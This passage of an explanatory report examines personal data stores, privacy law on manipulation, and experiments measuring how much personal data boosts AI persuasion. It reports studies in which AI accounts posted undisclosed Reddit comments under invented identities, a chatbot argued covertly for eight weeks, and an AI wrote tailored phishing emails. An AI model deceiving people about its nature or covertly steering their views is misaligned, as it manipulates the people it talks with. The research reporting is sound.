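Once ten friends have shared, a perfect data store saves you about 7 percentage points in the top row and 42 in the bottom row.

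These percentages can sound more alarming than they are because they measure the variance explained, not how often the company is right. Explaining 70% of the variance cuts the company's typical error by about 45%, enough to tell a firm conservative from a firm socialist but not one moderate from another.

A correlation of 0.8 is a very close match. The correlation matters most, because adding friends can't make up for a low one. Friends also resemble one another, so each new friend's data mostly repeats what the others' data has revealed. The proportion of variance explained never rises above *r*, however many friends share their data. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand friends would still leave at least 80% of the variance unexplained.

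The assumption about noise matters almost as much. The model assumes your data reveals a trait no more precisely than a friend's data does, which is reasonable for film choices or "likes" but not for a medical record. If your store held an exact record of the trait, releasing it would take the company from 70% to 100%, so withholding it would deny the company 30 points instead of 7. Personal data stores therefore do more to protect test results and bank balances than tastes.

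The model also assumes that the company already knows how strongly friends' traits correlate. A real company would have to estimate this from people whose traits it could observe. If those people differed from the people who refuse to share, perhaps because people with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse, its estimates would be worse than these figures suggest. But in the model, the company only has the data about you that you choose to share, while a real company could also use your public traces.

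### Why refusing seems less worthwhile

Acemoglu and colleagues built their model to explain why people who say they value privacy sell their data for so little. In the model, the lowest price someone will accept depends on how much their data would reveal beyond what is already known. Suppose Bridget would want £1 to have a trait revealed completely, and proportionately less for a partial disclosure. If the trait's correlation between friends is 0.8, she would sell her data for 50p if nobody else had shared, for 28p if one friend had and for 7p if ten had. She values her privacy just as much in each case, but her price falls because her friends' data has already revealed more about her.

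This weakens the supporters' argument where it relies on people refusing to share their data. A store forces the company to ask, but every friend who agrees gives Bridget less reason to say no. In the model's two-person version, the company makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer. At a correlation of 0.8, it can profitably buy both people's data even if they value their privacy at up to about 2.2 times what the information is worth to the company. Whenever that ratio is above 1, the trade does more harm than good, even though both people agreed to it. In the model, competition between companies doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse.

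The harm disappears if the people who care most about privacy don't resemble anyone else. For cases where they do, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a third party could remove the part of people's data that correlates with others' before a company receives it. One person's store couldn't do this alone because it can't determine how its owner's data relates to anyone else's.

*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm that has learned about its customers by trading with them and decides what to reveal to a later seller. Data about one customer changes the seller's beliefs about all similar customers, and therefore the prices it offers them, which can help or hurt them depending on which side of a pricing threshold they fall. In this model, requiring consent works better than data minimisation or no rules. A personal data store is a tool for asking consent,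 so the result suggests that stores could be useful when companies trade data, even if they can't stop the first company from drawing its own conclusions. But the result concerns prices, and a rule that improves prices may not reduce manipulation.

### What friends can't reveal

The argument from other people's data is much weaker for traits that a person's contacts don't share. Bridget's friends may vote as she does and earn about what she earns. They are less likely to share her fear of needles or her plan to leave the bus company, so their data would be little help in inferring either.

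Friends' data are even less useful for inferring passing states such as today's mood. If friends' moods on a given evening had a correlation of 0.05, data from ten of them would explain about 1% of the variance in Bridget's, while adding her own data would raise that to about 50%. If the bus company announced redundancies, a system could still guess from her colleagues' messages that she was having a bad evening too. On most days, though, a company would need recent data about Bridget to know how she felt.

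This matters for manipulation that depends on timing, such as the insurer's advertisement. From other people's data, the insurer could infer that Bridget probably had diabetes, but not which evenings her readings had frightened her.

Other people's data can still help the insurer even if their moods don't correlate with Bridget's. Mühlhoff lists frustration, loneliness and money trouble among the things that predictive models estimate. The insurer's system could learn from thousands of strangers' data that frightened patients tend to open its app late at night and reread the page on complications.

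Bridget can't withdraw the strangers' data, but the system also needs a signal from her. Mühlhoff calls such signals auxiliary data. They are usually easy to get and include browsing records, location and "likes". University of Pennsylvania researchers, for instance, have used Facebook data to predict diabetes. A store that kept these signals from the insurer would prevent the prediction, even if the insurer had a perfect model. Bridget's glucose monitor can send its readings only to her store, but the insurer can still record when she opens its own app.

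## The case for legal limits on what may be done to people

A law could forbid the insurer from timing its advertisements to when Bridget opens its app. Several legal scholars think this approach is generally better. They would leave people some say over their data but rely mainly on rules about what organisations may do with it, however they obtained it.

### Why consent is a weak foundation

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, has long argued against making individuals responsible for their own privacy. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he calls most consent to data use a fiction, partly because reading privacy notices takes too long. A 2008 study he cites put the average notice at 2,514 words and the time needed to read them at about 201 hours a year. By 2018, the notices of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words.

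Reading them would not solve the problem. Solove imagines a shop that offers a customer 10% off if she lets it track what she looks at on its website. She can see the value of the discount at once. Any harm from the tracking depends on products she hasn't looked at yet, on an algorithm she can't inspect and on the other people's data that the algorithm will compare with hers.

Some supporters of data stores hope that default settings will make these decisions for people. Solove notes that two earlier attempts to automate consent, a technical standard called P3P and the "Do Not Track" setting in web browsers, became irrelevant. He thinks the right choice depends too much on the circumstances for software to make it, except for people who want to refuse everything. Data stores would therefore serve those people much better than people who want to share a little.

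Solove also thinks that clearer consent can do harm, because a company with a documented "yes" may feel entitled to do more with the data. This applies strongly to a pod, which would hold an exact record of what Bridget had allowed. She could use the record against a company that exceeded its permission, but a company that harmed her within the terms of that permission could cite the same record in its defense.

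He would keep consent, since some people want to trade their data for discounts and the state would otherwise have to rule on almost every use. But consent would be only a weak licence, invalid if the company obtained it improperly, went against people's reasonable expectations, put its own interests first or created an unreasonable risk. Bridget's supermarket could recommend menus to her with her permission, but it couldn't start training an insurer's model on her purchases by adding a line to its terms.

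Solove and Hartzog (2024) are more pessimistic in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, predicting that people who receive control over their data "will give it right back" and that companies and lawmakers will then blame them. Much of their view of human nature comes from Kafka's fiction, which is weak evidence about how people would use a data store. Their other argument, that AI systems judge people by patterns in other people's data, is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone being careless.

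If consent isn't enough to protect people, the law needs another way to separate acceptable uses of data from harmful ones. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that nobody can tell how dangerous data is from the data alone. A record that Bridget buys sugar-free drinks is harmless when the supermarket uses it to restock a shelf, but she could lose her job if her employer used it to guess which staff would take sick leave.

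Solove has since compared the regulation he wants to that of food and drugs, where the manufacturer is responsible for safety. *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises Solove's list of measures, which includes strict data minimisation and liability for reckless design and for algorithms that cause harm. Schneier, who helps to build Solid's commercial version, did not say whether he agreed.

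### Adam, Ben and the tattoo

Viljoen's objection to individual control would hold even if everyone understood every request. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* describes a former gang member, Adam, who posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and trains a recognition system on its pictures. The police use the system to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share his pictures and approves of the result, but Ben had no say in it, even though he had shared nothing himself.

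In another version of the story, the authorities photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody. A right to refuse would probably protect both men in that case, because Adam would use it. Individual control therefore works when the people a company collects data from want the same thing as the people it later uses the data on. A personal data store would make Adam's choice more effective, but this would help Ben only if Adam chose to refuse.

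Viljoen calls the link between a person and the company collecting their data "vertical", and the links between people whom the data groups together "horizontal". Viljoen argues that learning about other people is a large part of why companies want a person's data. The effect on those other people is therefore unlike pollution, the kind of side effect economists often take it to be, because a factory's owners would get rid of the smoke if they could. Paying people for their data would not change why companies want it, and would put the most pressure to sell on those who most needed the money.

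Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which data to collect and what to do with it. This would give Ben a vote, but it might not protect him. Voters could easily approve of a system that matches gang tattoos, and Ben would then need a firm limit on what the police may do with a match.

### Reasonable inferences and loyal companies

One way to write such a limit is to regulate the inference itself. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, note that Facebook may be able to infer its users' sexual orientation, political opinions and imminent suicide attempts, and that other companies have used its data to decide who can have a loan. Under their proposal, a company would have to justify a high-risk inference in advance by explaining:

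- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and reliable.

The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The supermarket that gave Bridget a 43% chance of having diabetes might pass these tests if it only wanted to suggest recipes. It should fail if it sold her name to an insurer as a diabetic, because it would be wrong about 57% of the people it named. But the accuracy test doesn't block accurate predictions. If the insurer's app correctly detected that Bridget was frightened, the tests would block that inference only if it were judged unacceptable in itself. She could also use her right to challenge an inference only if she found out about it.

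Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* proposes applying controls earlier, to a model's ability to make sensitive inferences at all. Its proposals include compulsory impact assessments, which would not depend on people discovering what a system had inferred about them.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog would instead regulate the relationship between companies and the people who trust them with their data. Doctors and trustees owe a duty of loyalty, so they may not use their position against the people who rely on them. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog want to extend this duty to those companies. The law would presume that certain conduct is disloyal unless the company shows otherwise, which would move much of the burden of proof away from the customer. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022)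 adds specific rules for five activities, including personalisation and influencing.

AI assistants are an obvious candidate for a duty of loyalty. TeachPrivacy (2026), Solove's blog, quotes the law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched features that analyse people's medical records. Suppose Bridget lets her assistant read the glucose folder in her pod, and a food company pays the assistant's provider to favour its products. The pod would have worked as intended, and only a duty of loyalty would forbid the provider to take the money at her expense.

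A duty of loyalty is an imperfect defence against manipulation, though, because covertly steering Bridget towards better meals might count as loyal. The duty also depends on a relationship of trust, so it gives little protection to someone like Ben, who never dealt with the company. Richards and Hartzog answer the objections that loyalty is too vague and that it would entrench the surveillance business by making it respectable.

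### What European law already forbids

Two EU laws already limit what may be done to people. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, and Solove and Hartzog praise it for protecting people without making them protect themselves. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread their users' content to the public.

| Rule | Who must obey it | What an authority has to show |
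|---|---|---|
| AI Act: no subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | The technique materially impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm |
| AI Act: no exploiting of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same | The system materially distorted behaviour and caused or was likely to cause significant harm |
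| DSA: no advertisements targeted by sensitive data, such as health, politics or sexual orientation | Online platforms, except small firms | The platform chose the advertisement by profiling that used such data |
| DSA: no profiled advertisements for minors | The same | The platform profiled the viewer and was reasonably certain that they were a minor |
| DSA: a feed without profiling | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A recommendation system had no such option |

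The AI Act restricts manipulation more broadly but requires much more proof. An authority doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose. This helps when a model has learned by trial and error to exploit a weakness that no employee noticed. However, under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

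The DSA's advertising rules apply without proof that an ad harmed anyone or changed their decision. Its rule on feeds, like a data store, protects only people who choose to use it, so anyone who keeps the default can still get a feed built from their profile.

A company that breaks the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the fines that August, but by the end of that year no authority had announced a fine for manipulation. The DSA, whose fines can reach 6% of turnover, had produced more results. In 2024, after campaigners complained and the European Commission asked questions, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by the groups they had joined, which could reveal sensitive facts about them. In October 2025, in a case brought by the group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam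 court ordered Meta to make it easier to find a feed not based on profiling on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching users back to the profiling-based one. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, not for targeting.

### Two advertisements for Bridget

Suppose that Bridget lives in an EU country and sees two advertisements for the same insurance policy.

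The first ad appears on a social network, which has inferred from her post about the charity walk and the pages she reads that she has diabetes. The DSA forbids the ad if the network used health data to target her, even if she consented. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive when it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so an inferred diagnosis probably qualifies. A personal data store would have added no protection, because the post was public and the network could see from its own servers which pages she read.

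The network could try to avoid the ban by aiming the advertisement at people interested in low-sugar cooking. Solove's criticism of sensitive-data rules applies to this case. Rules that cover only explicit health labels let companies use a substitute, but if the rules cover everything that hints at health, nearly all personal data becomes sensitive and most organisations are already breaking the law. A rule about harmful uses would avoid this problem but would bring back the need to prove harm.

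The insurer's own app shows Bridget the second advertisement on evenings when her glucose readings have frightened her. The DSA's advertising rules don't apply because the app doesn't spread users' content to the public, so it isn't an online platform. The AI Act might apply, since the hidden timing looks like a manipulative technique. But an authority would have to show that Bridget bought a policy she would otherwise have refused, and that significant harm was at least likely. Overpaying by €10 a month might not count as significant harm. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would cover her only if her diabetes counted as a disability, because fear after a bad reading isn't one of the vulnerabilities it lists.

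A store would have helped here. Bridget could have refused the insurer access to her readings, and if she had granted it, the record of when the insurer read them would be useful evidence. Suppose that one evening in four is a bad one and that all eight of the insurer's advertisements arrived on bad evenings, soon after it had read her data. If the timing had nothing to do with how she was feeling, the chance of all eight arriving on bad evenings would be (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. The insurer could still reply that it advertises to customers who open its app late at night, and that frightened customers happen to do so. Investigators would need its internal records to test that explanation, and they would still have to prove harm.

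### Slow regulators and people who ignore them

The second advertisement shows why manipulation is hard to police even when it is illegal. People who don't know they are being influenced are unlikely to complain, and each person may see a different message. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, so regulators have no settled definition to adopt. Presuming disloyalty in defined situations, as Richards and Hartzog propose, would make cases easier to prove, but someone would still have to notice them.

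Enforcement is also slow. The Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening formal proceedings, and an advertiser could complete hundreds of campaigns in that time. Bridget's refusal in Solid, by contrast, would take effect at the insurer's next request.

Legal limits do least against people who intend to break the law. A fraudster who imitates Bridget's bank is already committing a crime, and a fine won't deter a foreign intelligence service. The DSA's rules still constrain such people when they buy advertisements, because the duty falls on the platform that selects the audience. The rules don't constrain them when they use fake accounts, private messages or their own AI models.

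Supporters of data stores can reply that a technical barrier works without a regulator. If Bridget's readings stay encrypted in a store, a criminal can't use them, whether or not any authority investigates. This is an advantage, but only for data that exists nowhere else and that no company has permission to read.

The barrier also fails if insurers require access to Bridget's readings before selling her a policy, as a bank might before making a loan. A law could forbid insurers from requiring it.

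## How much AI persuasion gains from personal data

The fourth premise in the supporters' argument is that AI systems have less influence over people when they have less information about them. Researchers have tested this by having chatbots argue with thousands of people, giving the chatbots personal information about some of them, and comparing how much opinions changed in that group and in the rest.

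### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their average final rating and that of a control group whom no model tried to persuade.

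The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating, and a written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train the model on earlier conversations labelled with the participants' opinions, their explanations and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. The third was to use a reward model, a separate system that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be. Using the same information, it selected the highest-scoring reply for that participant.

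Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect across all three methods, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without personalisation had an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

These figures give a rough estimate of what a data store could take away. If a model has an effect of *b* points without personal data and gains *g* points from it, hiding the data removes this share of the total:

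*g* / (*b* + *g*)

The average gain from personal data is 0.43 points of a total persuasive effect of 8.93, or about 5%. The ends of the interval for that gain give 2.5% and 7%. A gain of 1 point would be 1 / 9.5 of the total, or about 10%. A store that hid all of this data would therefore leave the model with 90% to 95% of its persuasive effect.

Even that assumes the store could hide everything the researchers supplied. Much of it was the participant's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it, which people tend to reveal once they start arguing.

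Some of the other changes that the researchers tried did little or nothing. Training open-source models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, for example, added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. But several changes added much more than personalisation did:

| Change to the AI system | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
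| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open-source models | 2.32 |
| A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The rows come from different comparisons, so they can't simply be added together. A company could make the last four changes without knowing anything about the people it wanted to persuade.

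The figure for telling models to give facts is the least secure. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instruction on four newer models with 12,988 people and found no overall benefit. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. This doesn't make personal data any more important, because the alternative was a plain instruction to persuade, with no advice on how, and the models still did better than a campaign video. On average, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while the video raised it by 13.5.

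### Why knowing the person adds so little

Tailoring an argument helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose a council wants support for a new bus lane and can argue for either shorter journeys or cleaner air. The shorter-journeys argument moves commuters by 9 points and parents by 8, while the cleaner-air argument moves commuters by 8 and parents by 9. If the town is split evenly between the two groups, using either argument for everyone moves opinion by 8.5 points on average. A council that knew which group each person belonged to could give everyone the more effective argument and move opinion by 9. The personal data would add half a point, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

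Now suppose that an argument about shorter journeys moves commuters by 12 points and parents by 9, while one about cleaner air moves them by 7 and 5. The groups respond differently, but the council should use the argument about shorter journeys for both, so the profile doesn't help it choose. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain they found as support for theories that people differ little in how they respond to political messages.

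A chatbot can also adapt to a user without a profile. If Bridget types that the buses on her street are always late, it can talk about late buses in its next reply. In the 2025 experiments, conversations moved opinion further than a fixed 200-word message did, by about 3 points with one model and 3.6 with another. Some of that advantage may come from responding to what people say about themselves, and a data store can't withhold what its owner types into the chat.

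### Larger and smaller gains in other studies

In 2024, early experiments seemed to contradict one another. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT to write messages for people with a particular trait, such as extraversion. Across seven studies with 1,788 people, 20 of 33 tests found a statistically significant benefit from matching the message to the person. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, likewise found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text matched their openness to new experience.

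Hackenburg and Margetts, however, found that tailoring political messages to people's demographic details did not make the messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they said this did not show that personalisation is useless. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they thought their result might be a lower bound on what such systems could do.

Part of the disagreement came from what each team measured. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how effective an advertisement seemed or how much they would pay, whereas the 2025 experiments asked people about the issue before and after seeing a message. People can find an advertisement persuasive without acting on it. In the one study that Matz and colleagues registered in advance, personalized messages got better ratings but did not significantly raise the amounts people said they would spend or donate.

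Most of these tests also compared a message that fitted the reader with one written for somebody else. An extravert who prefers a phone advertisement about parties to one about quiet evenings might like a generic advertisement just as much. Only the last study compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who first saw a generic one. When the same people rated both, the difference fell to $58. For a pair of trainers, personalisation made no significant difference to either measure.

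A year later, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported the result that most strongly suggested a large gain. In the study, 900 people debated for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

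That comparison changes both the opponent and the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in that calculation. In the corrected estimate, the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. If the facts made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% limit for significance. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison can't establish that personalisation helped.

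The odds ratio of 1.487 means that, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 with personal data had about a 60% chance of being more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (1.487 / (1 + 1.487)). The interval runs from 49% to 69%, so the experiment is compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on schools. GPT-4 either wrote each participant a generic message, wrote one tailored to their answers at the start of the survey, or held a short conversation with them. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one.

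This is consistent with the 2025 UK result. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43. The number of participants an experiment needs grows with the square of its target precision, so they would have needed about (1.5 / 0.43)², or twelve, times as many people. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports that personalised debates did worse than fixed arguments, but its 33 participants are too few to provide much evidence about a gain of this size.

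People can change their stated opinions without giving anything up, so experiments with money are a useful further test of persuasion. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or a human wrote each post. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite traits. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, the AI's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones. Personalisation increased donations in the second experiment, and false personalisation reduced them in the first.

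| Study | People | Personal data supplied | Compared with | Outcome | Gain from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, and up to nine other facts | The same models without the data | Change in opinion | 0.43 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Demographic and political facts | A generic message | Change in opinion | None detected |
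| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Agreement after a debate | Between 3% lower and 128% higher odds |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | 297 | One personality trait | A generic advertisement | Ratings and stated price | $58 to $117 for a trip; none detected for trainers |
| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | A generic post | Division of 10 cents, and ratings | A gain in the second experiment |

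In the two most precise studies of opinion, the gain was small or undetectable. The larger estimates have wide margins of error or rely on softer outcome measures. Some of the differences between studies may still be real. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the charity posts were limited to 280 characters. With so little room for evidence, the choice of appeal may matter more than in a long conversation. People also differ more in which holidays they enjoy than in which facts about the minimum wage impress them. Personal data could therefore be more useful for selling a trip or running a fraud than for a political campaign.

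Data stores could weaken personalised persuasion by leaving companies with thin profiles. A company with a thin profile may guess wrongly, and a message aimed at the wrong kind of person can be less persuasive than a generic one. But a company that noticed this would go back to the generic message, which needs no profile and works nearly as well.

### The Reddit experiment

All of these participants knew they were in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored arguments on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that an AI had written them.

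Some comments made a generic argument. For others, a second AI model guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the commenting model tailored its argument to those guesses. For a third group, the researchers trained the model on comments that had earned deltas in the past. According to their draft paper, the tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third group 9%. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%.

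The important comparison for personal data is between the tailored comments, 18% of which earned deltas, and the untailored ones, at 17%. News coverage focused instead on the AI being up to six times as persuasive as people. Taken at face value, the one-point difference means that tailoring accounted for about 6% of the deltas that the tailored comments earned, which is close to the estimate from the UK experiments. The draft's figures are weak evidence, however. The accounts also invented identities for themselves, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so readers may have responded to a false life story as well as to an argument.

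The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and manipulated people who came there to talk to other people. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that society needed to know how well such techniques worked before somebody malicious used them. The university's ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

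A personal data store would have offered the forum's users no protection, since the researchers worked entirely from public posts.

### What makes the strongest systems persuasive

AI models have become much better at persuasion since then, and the improvement doesn't seem to depend on personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

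The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. To see whether this accounted for the AI's advantage, the researchers held it to human speed and length. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

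The human persuaders gained no such advantage from paying attention to the individual. They said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

The AI also persuaded people to donate more real money than human canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

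If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims a chatbot makes, a rule that slowed chatbots or shortened their replies could reduce it far more than a data store could. The AI lost 4.2 points at human speed, about ten times what the models in the 2025 experiments gained from personal data. Such a rule would also make chatbots worse for all their other uses, and it would do nothing about false claims.

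Much of this influence fades. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In these experiments, people discussed a topic that the researchers had chosen. To influence its users in daily life, an assistant would have to wait for the topic to come up or raise it without arousing suspicion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that works by building a chatbot and paying 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks.

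After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). It did so only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about money or jobs. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 point, though the true effect could be zero. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single open argument about the policy, which shifted support by 21 points.

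The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added a news story and suggested questions about the economy, 40% of users in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received a covert argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open one.

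Manipulation often depends on being hidden, and the covert chatbot could not argue at length without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Users also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An assistant trained to persuade might do better, since this one was only given different instructions.

The experiment does not show how much personal information contributed, or what a data store would have changed, because the chatbot could use such information in every group. The researchers asked participants who already used an AI assistant to bring a summary of their preferences from it. Even with these summaries and a month of interaction, the covert chatbot barely influenced its users.

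### Choosing whom to persuade

The supporters' fourth premise is about both what to show people and whom to target. Experiments on tailoring test only what to show them, because the researchers choose the participants.

The 2025 UK experiments suggest how much a campaign could gain by choosing whom to persuade. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points among all participants but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the position. A campaign that could hold only a limited number of conversations would therefore gain an average of 5.8 more points per conversation by talking only to people who disagreed, more than thirteen times the gain from tailoring. Much of the difference probably arises because people who already agree have little room to move, but the campaign would still benefit.

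Finding opponents requires just one fact about each person. A store could withhold that fact only if it appeared nowhere else, and it often does appear elsewhere. The council could learn enough about Bridget's views on a bus lane from her public posts about late buses. A chatbot can also ask people directly. Because each additional AI conversation costs so little, a campaign with a good chatbot might try to talk to everyone instead of choosing whom to contact. Selection is most useful when each contact is expensive, as in door-to-door canvassing.

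### What the experiments left out

The largest gap in this evidence is that researchers gave the AI systems very little personal data. If Bridget had taken part in the debates with GPT-4, the researchers would have given it her gender, age, employment status, ethnicity, education and political affiliation. It would have had no data about her diabetes, the weeks when money is short or the evenings when her readings frighten her. A personal data store might hold years of such records.

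Argyle and colleagues suggest that tailoring might work better with background information that is difficult to obtain. But more data doesn't automatically help. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a person's whole personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait in turn, so they went back to using a single trait. Newer models would probably combine the information more skilfully. In the UK experiments, even the methods that used nine extra facts and special training gained less than a point, though facts like age and party reveal little about what a person fears.

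Some research has begun to use richer personal data. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for advice on five consecutive days, with some of the models drawing on earlier conversations. They studied how personalised advice affects people, but did not set out to test how far a system with its own goal could move them.

The earlier formula shows how much more valuable intimate records would have to be to change the conclusion. It starts from the same 8.5 points without personal data:

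| Points that personal data adds | Share of the total effect that hiding it removes |
|---|---|
| 0.43, the measured average | 5% |
| 1, the highest measured | 10% |
| 2.29, as much as the instruction to give facts | 21% |
| 4.3, ten times the measured average | 34% |
| 8.5, twenty times the measured average | 50% |

No study has shown gains like those in the lower rows, or been designed in a way that could rule them out. Such a study would be hard to run ethically, because researchers would have to collect people's most private records and use them to exploit a weakness. Participants who had agreed to this would also be on their guard.

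An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose one person in fifty has a weakness that only a detailed profile reveals, and exploiting it moves that person by 20 points. The average across everyone would rise by 20 / 50, or 0.4 points, almost exactly the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their result doesn't show that this is happening, since they supplied no such profiles. But if it is, a data store could protect those people from most of the harm while hardly changing the average.

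## Scams, advertising and pricing that use personal data

A scammer can make money even if nine people in ten ignore the message, so a message's average effect matters less in fraud than in politics. Advertisers and shops want a sale or a higher price, which is more specific than a change of opinion. Personal data may be more useful to all of them than it was to chatbots arguing about politics.

### Phishing emails

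Phishing scammers pose as trustworthy senders so that people will click on a link or give away information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write them an email by hand. Their AI system did the same job for about four cents. They tested its emails on 101 volunteers from around universities. Among those who received an email the AI had tailored to them, 54% clicked on the link, compared with 12% of those who received an ordinary scam email.

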